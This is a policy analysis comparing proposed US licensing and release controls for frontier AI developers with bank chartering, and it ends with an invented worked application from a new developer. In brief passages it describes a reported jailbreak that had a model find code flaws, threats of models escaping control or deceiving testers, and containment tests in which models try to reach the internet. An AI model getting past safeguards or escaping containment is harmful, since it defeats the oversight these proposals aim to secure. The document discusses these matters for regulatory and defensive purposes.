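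The cost would fall hardest on small companies. A chief safety officer paid $300,000 a year, for example, would take up 15 percent of the budget of a startup that spends $2 million, but 0.03 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion. The startup would also have to prepare certifications every quarter and find three directors to fill the required seats. Jayapal hopes that breaking up the largest companies would let responsible alternatives emerge, but her conditions could keep some of those alternatives from starting.

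States could adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, objects to this kind of arrangement. He argued at the December conference that differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

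Schruers's complaint has some force against Jayapal's plan, because a company with a federal charter could still have to satisfy 50 states. A national bank also accepts federal supervision, but its charter frees it from many state requirements. On the other hand, a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made this point against a proposal to block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. His objection applies equally to a charter that Congress would reconsider only once a decade, so the officials who supervised the company in between would have to do most of the work of responding to new dangers.

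Opponents also say that strict American rules would let China take the lead. The Common Dreams essay argues that countries can solve this problem by treaty, as they did with nuclear weapons, and that inspectors could monitor the few factories that make advanced chips and the huge data centers that use them. No such treaty exists, and in September Trump and China agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. An American licensing law would probably take effect before any treaty, so Congress would have to decide whether the law was worth having even if China did not follow.

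### What counts as an AI company

The framework does not define "AI company," Broadband Breakfast reported, so it is not yet clear who would need a charter. OpenAI plainly would, but the law might or might not cover a hospital that trains a program to read its own X-rays, or a startup that sells homework help using OpenAI's model.

A broad definition of "AI company" would cause particular trouble because of the limits on ownership. Many banks develop AI to detect fraud. If that made a bank an AI company, it would need an AI charter, but a chartered AI company could not own a banking business. The bank would have to stop developing its own fraud-detection AI or give up banking. Retailers that build systems to recommend products would face a similar choice.

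A narrow definition would be easier to avoid. If it covered only companies whose main business was AI, a conglomerate could keep its AI work inside a much larger business and claim not to be an AI company. The law would also have to say whether the $1 billion threshold applied to the AI business alone or to the whole corporate group, since this could determine whether Congress or the Authority decided on the charter.

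These gaps are normal in a framework, and Jayapal can fill them when she writes a bill. An agency could take years to fill them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report. Companies waiting for a definition of "AI company" would not know whether they were allowed to operate.

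One solution would be a computing threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. But this would leave out a company that used someone else's model to sell a chatbot to teenagers, and protecting children from such chatbots is one of Jayapal's main aims. She could instead require a charter only for developers of the most powerful models and write separate rules for anyone who sells a chatbot to the public. That would be easier to enforce, but she would have to give up the idea of a single charter for every AI company.

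## Federal control of AI model releases in 2026 and the bills before Congress

Jayapal's charter would need a new law, but the Trump administration had already taken AI models off the market without one. In June 2026 it used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to withhold a model from the general public. Release controls like these delay, restrict or stop a particular model but leave its developer free to carry on the rest of its business. Most of the legislation that members of Congress and companies drafted in the following months would also control models without deciding who may build them.

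### The restrictions of June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cybersecurity capabilities could also help hackers. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The order did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to the Center for American Progress' 2026 analysis *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*.

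Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer in order to comply. It evidently had no quick way to check its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider whether they need such checks.

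The order did not explain the national security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor flaws that were already public. Anthropic said other models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the US government and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of requests. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was right.

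On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the two models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing future ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reported that Anthropic also promised new filters for harmful cybersecurity requests and said it would give the government access to models before release.

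OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

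### Why critics call this licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, because the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the government's request, but officials had just shut down a competitor's best products, and OpenAI had reason to fear the same treatment. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also describes the June restrictions as de facto licensing.

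The administration says that developers cooperate voluntarily and that its executive order rules out mandatory licensing. The administration based the June order on its national security powers over exports, and Lutnick presented the outcome as joint work that would strengthen American leadership in AI. Yet he also said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, and he wrote in his letter that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the models. For 18 days, then, exporting the models required a license, and this requirement kept Americans from using them too.

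The effect can fairly be called licensing, but Anthropic had neither the published criteria nor the written reasons that the OCC gives a bank it refuses. Anthropic received an order without details on a Friday evening and negotiated an end to it.

A procedure this loose is easy to abuse. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the company could reasonably wonder whether the June order was partly retaliation. The Center for American Progress adds that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The Center offers no evidence of this and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

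In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it, so the public doesn't know what developers have agreed to do or how officials decide that a model is ready for release. Several senators wrote to ask for these details. The secrecy matters most to new developers because they cannot prepare for a standard they haven't seen.

### An industry-funded regulator

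On July 14, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a new regulator based on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

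*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that under Hassabis's version, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, developers would have to submit a model in order to offer it in the United States.

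FINRA is a private organization, but its rules bind its members with the force of law. The SEC approves those rules and can change them. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes an AI version that would cover any developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board, as they do on FINRA's board, where the split is 12 to 10. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court.

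Thomas would fund the body with a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would make it less dependent on any single developer. The body could then pay skilled AI engineers the roughly $1 million a year he estimates they cost, which Congress does not let agencies do. He also points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss a private board. The events of June make that a strong argument, but the president would still control the supervising agency, which could veto the body's rules and write its own if the body failed to act.

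The usual worry about such a body is that the industry will control it. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that AI companies pay for testing equipment but contribute nothing toward deciding what counts as "safe." Companies would also have to commit money and model access together for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

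They also doubt that a test just before release can establish much, because models keep changing and the science of testing them is immature. They would have the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. Such a body would resemble a bank supervisor more than an agency that approves products.

FINRA also controls entry to its industry. It examines a new brokerage firm's business plan, managers and finances, and the firm generally cannot deal with the public until FINRA admits it. Thomas's plan has no equivalent, since a developer would come under the rules once it had a large enough model. He thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary version under existing law, but that compulsory membership would require a statute.

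### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions by the time of release. It must also tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is following the plan. A "very large" developer must hire a second kind of inspector to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

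A large developer also may not develop or operate its most powerful models without registering with the Commerce Department. To register, it only has to pay a fee and file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it. The duty starts 90 days after the developer becomes large, by which time it has spent at least $1 billion. Registration is therefore more like filing incorporation papers than applying for a bank charter.

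The bill would create a license for independent verification organizations, which would inspect very large developers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its testing methods and its staff's qualifications. To grant the license, a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The official would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete. This process is close to the OCC's review of a proposed bank's managers and business plan. That kind of review may work better for inspectors than for AI models, because officials can judge an inspector's independence and methods in advance more easily than they can predict what a future model will do.

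The inspector would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were acceptable. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If an inspector expected a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and saw a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so the safeguards would be acceptable. A very profitable model could therefore carry more risk than a less useful one, even if the people in danger got few of the benefits.

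If the inspector found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about them. The inspector would then send the Commerce Department, through the developer, an opinion on whether this was enough. The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the recommended changes, although the department's rules might. ARI complained that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and this bill only partly fills that gap.

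### How the government could stop a model under the House bill

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or use a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

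The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years.

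Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order as short as Anthropic's 18-day suspension could therefore end before the hearing did, without a judge considering it. The developer would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, because the secretary would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and would have 14 days to answer a request to withdraw it. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but the secretary would not have to publish an order unless it was final.

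The bill would forbid every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That ban might not have prevented the June order, because officials could have said they were restricting foreign access for some other national security reason. A court would then have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their motive.

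An emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded a published model.

### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar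 wanted developers to work with government experts on the tests.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. It sets the same thresholds for harm as the House bill, more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, CNA reported. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

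The main difference from the House bill is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop a model and could not do so itself. No other agency could suspend a model. Under this rule, the department would have had to show a judge its evidence in June before Anthropic's customers lost access. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, but it had already said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

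Going to a judge takes time, though courts can issue emergency orders within hours, and few judges know much about AI. The standard of proof may be the bigger obstacle. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government could still act, because the test concerns future harm, but it would have to convince a judge that an unprecedented disaster was near.

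### How the plans compare

| | Practice since June 2026 | FINRA-style body | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most advanced models; exact criteria unpublished | Frontier developers; Thomas suggests a threshold of 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers of the most capable models | The largest developers, under Anthropic's June framework |
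| When outsiders examine them | Before release | Up to 30 days before release | At least every six months for very large developers | Undecided | Periodically |
| What they examine | Cybersecurity risks in June; full criteria unpublished | Cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities | The developer's safety plan, management and safeguards | Undecided | The developer and its models |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Department, through export controls | The body, once its review is compulsory | Commerce secretary | The government; agency not reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
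| How that decision is reviewed | Informal negotiation in June | Thomas suggests the board, the supervising agency, then a court | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court once the order is final | Federal court | The judge decides before the model stops |

The House and Anthropic bills differ from bank chartering in who bears the burden of proof. A bank's organizers must convince the OCC before they get a charter, but under either bill the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, and the model would stay available if it could not. That difference could decide many cases when nobody can measure a model's risks well.

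### State laws and the next Congress

The House bill would bar states from adding new requirements for developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state, and Illinois's SB 315 requires them to undergo independent audits. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The Senate and Anthropic drafts would also override some state laws, but ARI would allow this only under a strong federal law and only for the subjects that law covered.

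None of these plans had become law by early December. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the House bill beyond its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. No later vote or published text of the Senate draft was publicly known. The House bill will lapse on January 3, when the new Congress convenes.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda. In the House, Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to lead one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats will have, so a bill with sponsors from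 both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act, would have better prospects than Jayapal's charter.

### Which developers the thresholds would cover

Most of these plans combine a computing threshold with a test of the company's size. The House bill defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $10 billion and $5 billion. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover a company that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest $1 billion a year in research spending alone.

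Using "and" rather than "or" makes a big difference for new companies. The table applies the three tests to hypothetical developers that have each trained a model above the computing threshold.

| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $1.2 billion a year, no revenue yet | Lowest tier only | Covered | Covered |
| Spends $400 million a year, earns $30 million a year | Large | Not covered | Not covered |
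| Spends $5 billion a year, earns $4 billion a year | Very large | Covered | Covered |

The first developer is the kind of newcomer that an entry license would examine most closely. Under the House bill, it could spend $3.6 billion in three years without having to register or undergo an audit, because it has no customers. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many people use a company's products and whether it can afford an audit, but a poor one to whether an unreleased model is dangerous or could be stolen.

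Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary federal red tape. The bill could exempt more companies over time, because it allows the under secretary to raise the thresholds but never to lower them. If new methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, the companies building them might fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could restore coverage.

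### Regulating companies and stopping models

Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mixture of model and company tests a sensible intermediate step, though they would prefer company tests alone. One reason is that training computation is hard to count. A developer might restart a failed training run from an earlier point, or use one model to write training material for another, and the law would have to specify whether that computation counts. A threshold for each model could also miss a system in which hundreds of small models work together.

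Even an accurate count would not reveal dangers that come from combining models. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker one that has some. Each might pass a test alone, but someone using them together could do serious harm. An examiner looking at the whole company would be more likely to notice the danger. The company could also report regularly on its findings across all its systems, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was "new."

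A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that bank regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be easy to spot among so few developers. They have no good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, in which case rules for the largest developers would miss much of the risk.

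One argument for acting on particular models is that a well-run company can still produce a dangerous one. In June the government left Anthropic's other models alone. If it could only have suspended the company's license, it would have had to cut off every product or do nothing. With power over particular models, officials could also act against a small developer that fell below every spending threshold. And they could test the finished model before release instead of relying on the developer's plans, as an entry license does.

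However, release controls come too late if a thief copies a model during training or the developer misuses it internally. The House bill deals with internal misuse by letting the secretary restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

Regulators can combine the two approaches, as bank supervisors do when they examine a whole bank and also order it to stop a particular practice. The House bill combines them for the largest developers. Inspectors would watch the company, and the secretary would keep the power to stop a model. But the bill would not give officials a chance to examine a new developer's managers, security and finances before the developer trained its first powerful model.

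## A worked application from a new AI developer

Marlpit AI and all its figures are invented. Its five founders used to work for established developers and now plan to train a frontier model. Investors have promised $2.4 billion. Marlpit will pay $1.5 billion of that to rent 30,000 AI chips from a cloud company for two years, which leaves $900 million. The cloud company also owns 30 percent of Marlpit. The founders expect their first revenue 30 months after they apply for a license.

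In this example, Congress has passed a law requiring companies to get a license before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a new agency decides on applications much as the OCC does with bank charters.

### From bank criteria to AI criteria

eCFR's *Organizing a national bank or Federal savings association* sets out the OCC's main criteria for a charter. Each has a rough counterpart for an AI developer, and published proposals already cover some of these counterparts.

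*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, would require a license to train any model using more than 10^25 operations. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting down a dangerous system. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more gradual path. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for each run. Anthropic's (2026) framework sets out duties on security, testing and reporting but does not propose a license for developers. None of the three would have a regulator examine a developer's finances or investors as the OCC examines a bank's, so those parts of the example are inferred.

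| The OCC examines | An AI agency could examine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Development plan: computing, expected capabilities, internal use and release | Belfield and ControlAI propose parts of this |
| Managers and directors | Managers and directors, including who can stop a training run | Anthropic proposes a named officer; the rest is inference |
| Capital and prospects for profit | Money to maintain safeguards, survive a delay and shut down | Inference from bank rules |
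| Safe and sound operation | Security and risk controls | Smith, Belfield and Anthropic propose this |
| Sponsor's record | Record of the main investors | Inference from bank rules |

The tests an examiner would run and the grounds for refusal are also inferences, except where a named source proposes them.

### When the company should apply

Marlpit would not meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for large developers until after it had trained and released its model. It would also fall below Anthropic's alternative threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending, because it will spend less than that in the year before its first large training run.

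Planned training computation is a better trigger than a model's abilities because the company knows it before the run begins. Belfield points out that abilities often become clear only afterwards. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against using training computation alone, and o1-mini showed that a capable model could fall below a computation threshold.

The law could also require a company to apply if its smaller model showed a dangerous ability in mandatory tests. There is some precedent for this among small developers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has written a template policy for companies that have not reached the frontier. A company that adopts it promises to test for hazardous capabilities during development and to have safeguards ready before its models acquire those capabilities.

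A company might not apply for a license. ControlAI's proposal would guard against this by requiring licenses for data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second and making them check their customers. If each of Marlpit's chips performs 10^15 useful operations a second, its cluster would run at 300 times that threshold. The cloud company would then have to see Marlpit's license before allowing the run.

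Marlpit should also apply before it signs a computing contract that it cannot cancel. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that such contracts give a developer a powerful incentive not to pause. Agency officials might also hesitate to refuse a company that would still owe $1.5 billion for computers it could not use. In the example, Marlpit can cancel its contract without penalty until it has final approval. The cloud company would probably charge extra for this right, but the agency could reasonably require it. Bank organizers likewise bear the cost of preparing an application that the OCC denies.

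### The development plan

Marlpit wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its 30,000 chips could do this in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Its cloud contract covers two years, which is enough time for six such runs. Marlpit might need the rest of the time for experiments and for serving customers. If its plan includes only one run and does not account for the spare capacity, an examiner should ask what else it intends to train.

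Forecasting the model's capabilities is harder. Marlpit could start with the four risks in Anthropic's framework: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. For each, it would train small models, measure their abilities and project the results to the full run. It would also specify what result would make it stop. The examiner could have outside evaluators repeat the tests on the small models and ask how accurate the staff's earlier forecasts had been.

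Several proposals would have a developer present this material as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a regime in which a developer would have to justify releasing a model before starting to develop it.

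Marlpit could not honestly do that, because it does not know what the finished model will be able to do. It could, as Belfield suggests, make the narrower argument that the training run itself is acceptably safe. The run's safety depends largely on whether the company can contain the model, protect it from theft and stop the run. An examiner can inspect those arrangements in advance.

The plan should treat internal use separately from release. A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, sometimes with access to company systems that no customer would get. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, in connection with the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further and describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use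 and another before release. Marlpit would have to specify which employees could use its model, what tools the model could operate and whether it could write code for its successor. Marlpit would also have to choose between running the model on its own servers and publishing it.

If the plan did not define internal use or release, the agency should return it, as the OCC does with a bank plan that does not define its products. It should refuse a license if Marlpit intended to publish the model before outsiders had tested it, if no test result would make the company stop, or if results from the small models contradicted the forecasts and Marlpit would not revise the forecasts.

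### Managers and board

Anthropic's framework would have each large developer name the officer mainly responsible for carrying out its safety policy. The voluntary commitment that leading AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 calls for more. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company must give an internal team the authority to apply its safety controls and must appoint an independent board committee to oversee that team.

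At Marlpit, the chief executive is also the safety officer, and the company has not yet hired a head of security. Three founders and two investors make up the board.

An examiner would check the founders' careers with former employers and interview each founder separately. The examiner could ask which test result would make them stop the training run, and who would give the order. If the founders gave different answers, the written rule would probably not be followed when stopping became expensive.

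The examiner should also read the managers' contracts. The OCC warns new banks against pay that rewards unsafe practices, such as bonuses based only on growth. The closest equivalent at Marlpit would be a bonus for releasing the model by a certain date, because managers would lose money by ordering more tests.

The OCC also wants directors who can challenge the managers, including some from outside the company. Marlpit's two investors are not employees, but they would profit from an early release. The agency could require at least one director with no financial interest in the release date and give that director the power to delay the release.

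The vacant security post should not prevent preliminary approval, since the OCC lets a bank finish choosing its senior executives before final approval. The agency should refuse final approval if the post is still vacant or if nobody can stop the run over the chief executive's objection. It should refuse at either stage if the founders have misled it.

Few people have managed a frontier training run, so strictly requiring that experience would limit entry to former employees of the established developers and anyone they could recruit. Marlpit's founders qualify, but the agency could also accept a security chief who had protected a nuclear laboratory or a bank's payment systems. The agency would have a similar problem hiring examiners because, as Smith points out, the federal government lacks machine learning expertise.

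### The funding test

The OCC asks whether a bank has enough capital and can expect to make a profit. For an AI developer, the more relevant question is whether it could still pay for its safeguards if its plans were delayed or failed.

Marlpit spends $20 million a month on safety, security and compliance. It needs enough money to cover that cost for the 30 months before it has revenue, plus a reserve for another 12 months in case it has to shut down. The example leaves out researchers' salaries and other running costs, which a real test would have to include.

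| | Plan on schedule | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Months until revenue | 30 | 36 |
| Months of shutdown reserve | 12 | 12 |
| Cost at $20 million a month | $840 million | $960 million |
| Money left after computing commitments | $900 million | $900 million |
| Result | $60 million to spare | $60 million short |

The plan passes if everything goes on schedule and fails after a six-month delay. Marlpit could afford a delay of only three months.

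Delays are common enough to plan for. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards. In November it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that could not afford to wait would have a strong reason to decide its model was ready.

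If Marlpit failed, someone would have to guard or securely delete its model, preserve records for investigators and help customers switch to another product. The reserve would pay for this, much as Ripple's bank must set aside money for its closure. The OCC also told fintech applicants it would expect contingency plans from special purpose banks.

Twelve months is an assumption. A company that failed before it had any customers might need only a few weeks, while one whose model ran hospital software might need longer. Whatever the period, Marlpit should keep the money in a separate account and spend it only with the agency's consent, because managers who are running out of money will be tempted to use the reserve to try to save the company.

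An examiner could verify the $900 million from bank statements and investors' signed commitments, and the $20 million from contracts and payroll. The examiner should also look for missing costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its use of computing. If Marlpit needed similar monitoring and had not budgeted for it, it could have to spend another $300 million, or 20 percent of its computing contract. The remaining $600 million would cover the 30 months before revenue but leave nothing for a shutdown.

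The timing of a delay matters too. If Marlpit had to pause for six months after the two-year computing contract started, it might need to rent the chips for another six months. At $62.5 million a month, that would cost $375 million and raise the shortfall from $60 million to $435 million.

Marlpit could fix the original problem by raising another $60 million or getting a written promise of that amount from the cloud company. It could also cut its monthly spending on safeguards to $18.75 million, so that $900 million would last 48 months. The agency should not accept that cut without good reason, because that would reward Marlpit for spending less on safety. It should first decide which safeguards the company needs and then test whether the company can pay for them. If Marlpit still could not survive a six-month delay when it asked for final approval, the agency should refuse.

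### Security and risk controls

Belfield suggests using a scale of five security levels developed at RAND. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need to be at the top of the scale to protect itself against a foreign government. When he wrote in September 2024, no AI company had reached the third level. Marlpit claims it will reach that level before its large run.

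It could support that claim with the kinds of documents established developers already publish. A safety framework explains how a developer tests for serious risks and what it will do about them. A system card reports a particular model's tests and known limitations. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology considers transparency the easiest part of frontier regulation to set up, because lawmakers can borrow from existing documents.

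These documents are weaker evidence than they appear. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about OpenAI's proposed federal rules, under which a developer would write its own framework and report, and decide what to redact. The annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. The Institute proposes that developers give a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy.

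Marlpit has even less to show. It has no system card because it has no large model, and its staff could adapt another company's framework in an afternoon. An examiner should therefore use Marlpit's framework mainly as a list of things to inspect.

An examiner could use OpenAI's November account as a guide. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with AI agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Marlpit could run the same exercise with its small models while the examiner watched.

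Outside testers could try to steal a dummy file standing in for the finished model, with one of them posing as a disloyal employee. Anthropic's framework similarly calls for regular tests of a developer's defenses against outsiders and insiders. The examiner could also time how long the staff take to shut down a small training run when ordered to without warning.

The agency should refuse final approval if a tester copied the dummy file without anyone noticing, if the staff could not stop the run, or if the training computers had an unmonitored connection to the internet. Marlpit could then fix the problem and ask for another inspection. The agency should hold established developers to the same standard. If they did not meet the third security level either, refusing Marlpit for that reason would mainly protect them from a competitor.

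Someone would also have to choose the testers. The Cato Institute likes the White House commitment partly because companies can pick their own auditors, who don't need a government license. Anthropic warns that companies may look for the most lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic's approach is safer for an entry license, since a newcomer's survival may depend on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than private firms.

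### The backers' record

The OCC judges a sponsored bank mainly by its sponsor. Marlpit's closest equivalent to a sponsor is the cloud company, which owns 30 percent of Marlpit and would keep Marlpit's model in one of its own data centers. If that data center had unresolved security problems, Marlpit would inherit them, much as Wise's proposed bank would have inherited the Wise group's compliance problems.

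The examiner would ask other regulators what they had found at the cloud company, and would check which of its employees could reach the model. The examiner should also review the contracts between the two companies. According to the OCC, a bank generally has to deal with its affiliates on market terms so that they cannot take advantage of it. Marlpit's $1.5 billion contract works out at about $2.85 per chip per hour, which the examiner could compare with the prices other customers pay. If the price were inflated, Marlpit would be paying one of its owners money that it needed for its safeguards.

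An AI agency might need to check foreign investors more closely. When the same people control a new American bank and a foreign one, the OCC wants to know how the foreign bank's supervisors view its condition and how the foreign bank might affect the new one. An AI agency could ask similar questions about an investor who also controlled a foreign developer and could pass Marlpit's methods to it.

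The agency should refuse a license if an investor concealed its ownership, or if a contract let an investor take a copy of the model or demand its release by a certain date. Past misconduct in an unrelated business should count for less, but the agency would have to explain why it considered the business unrelated. The OCC did not adequately explain this when it approved Ripple.

### Two approvals and an inspection

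After preliminary approval, Marlpit could hire the rest of its staff, set up the chips and train small models, but could not begin the large run. The agency might allow each small model up to 3 × 10^24 operations, or 1 percent of the total planned for the large run. Training a model at that limit would take a little over a day on the full cluster.

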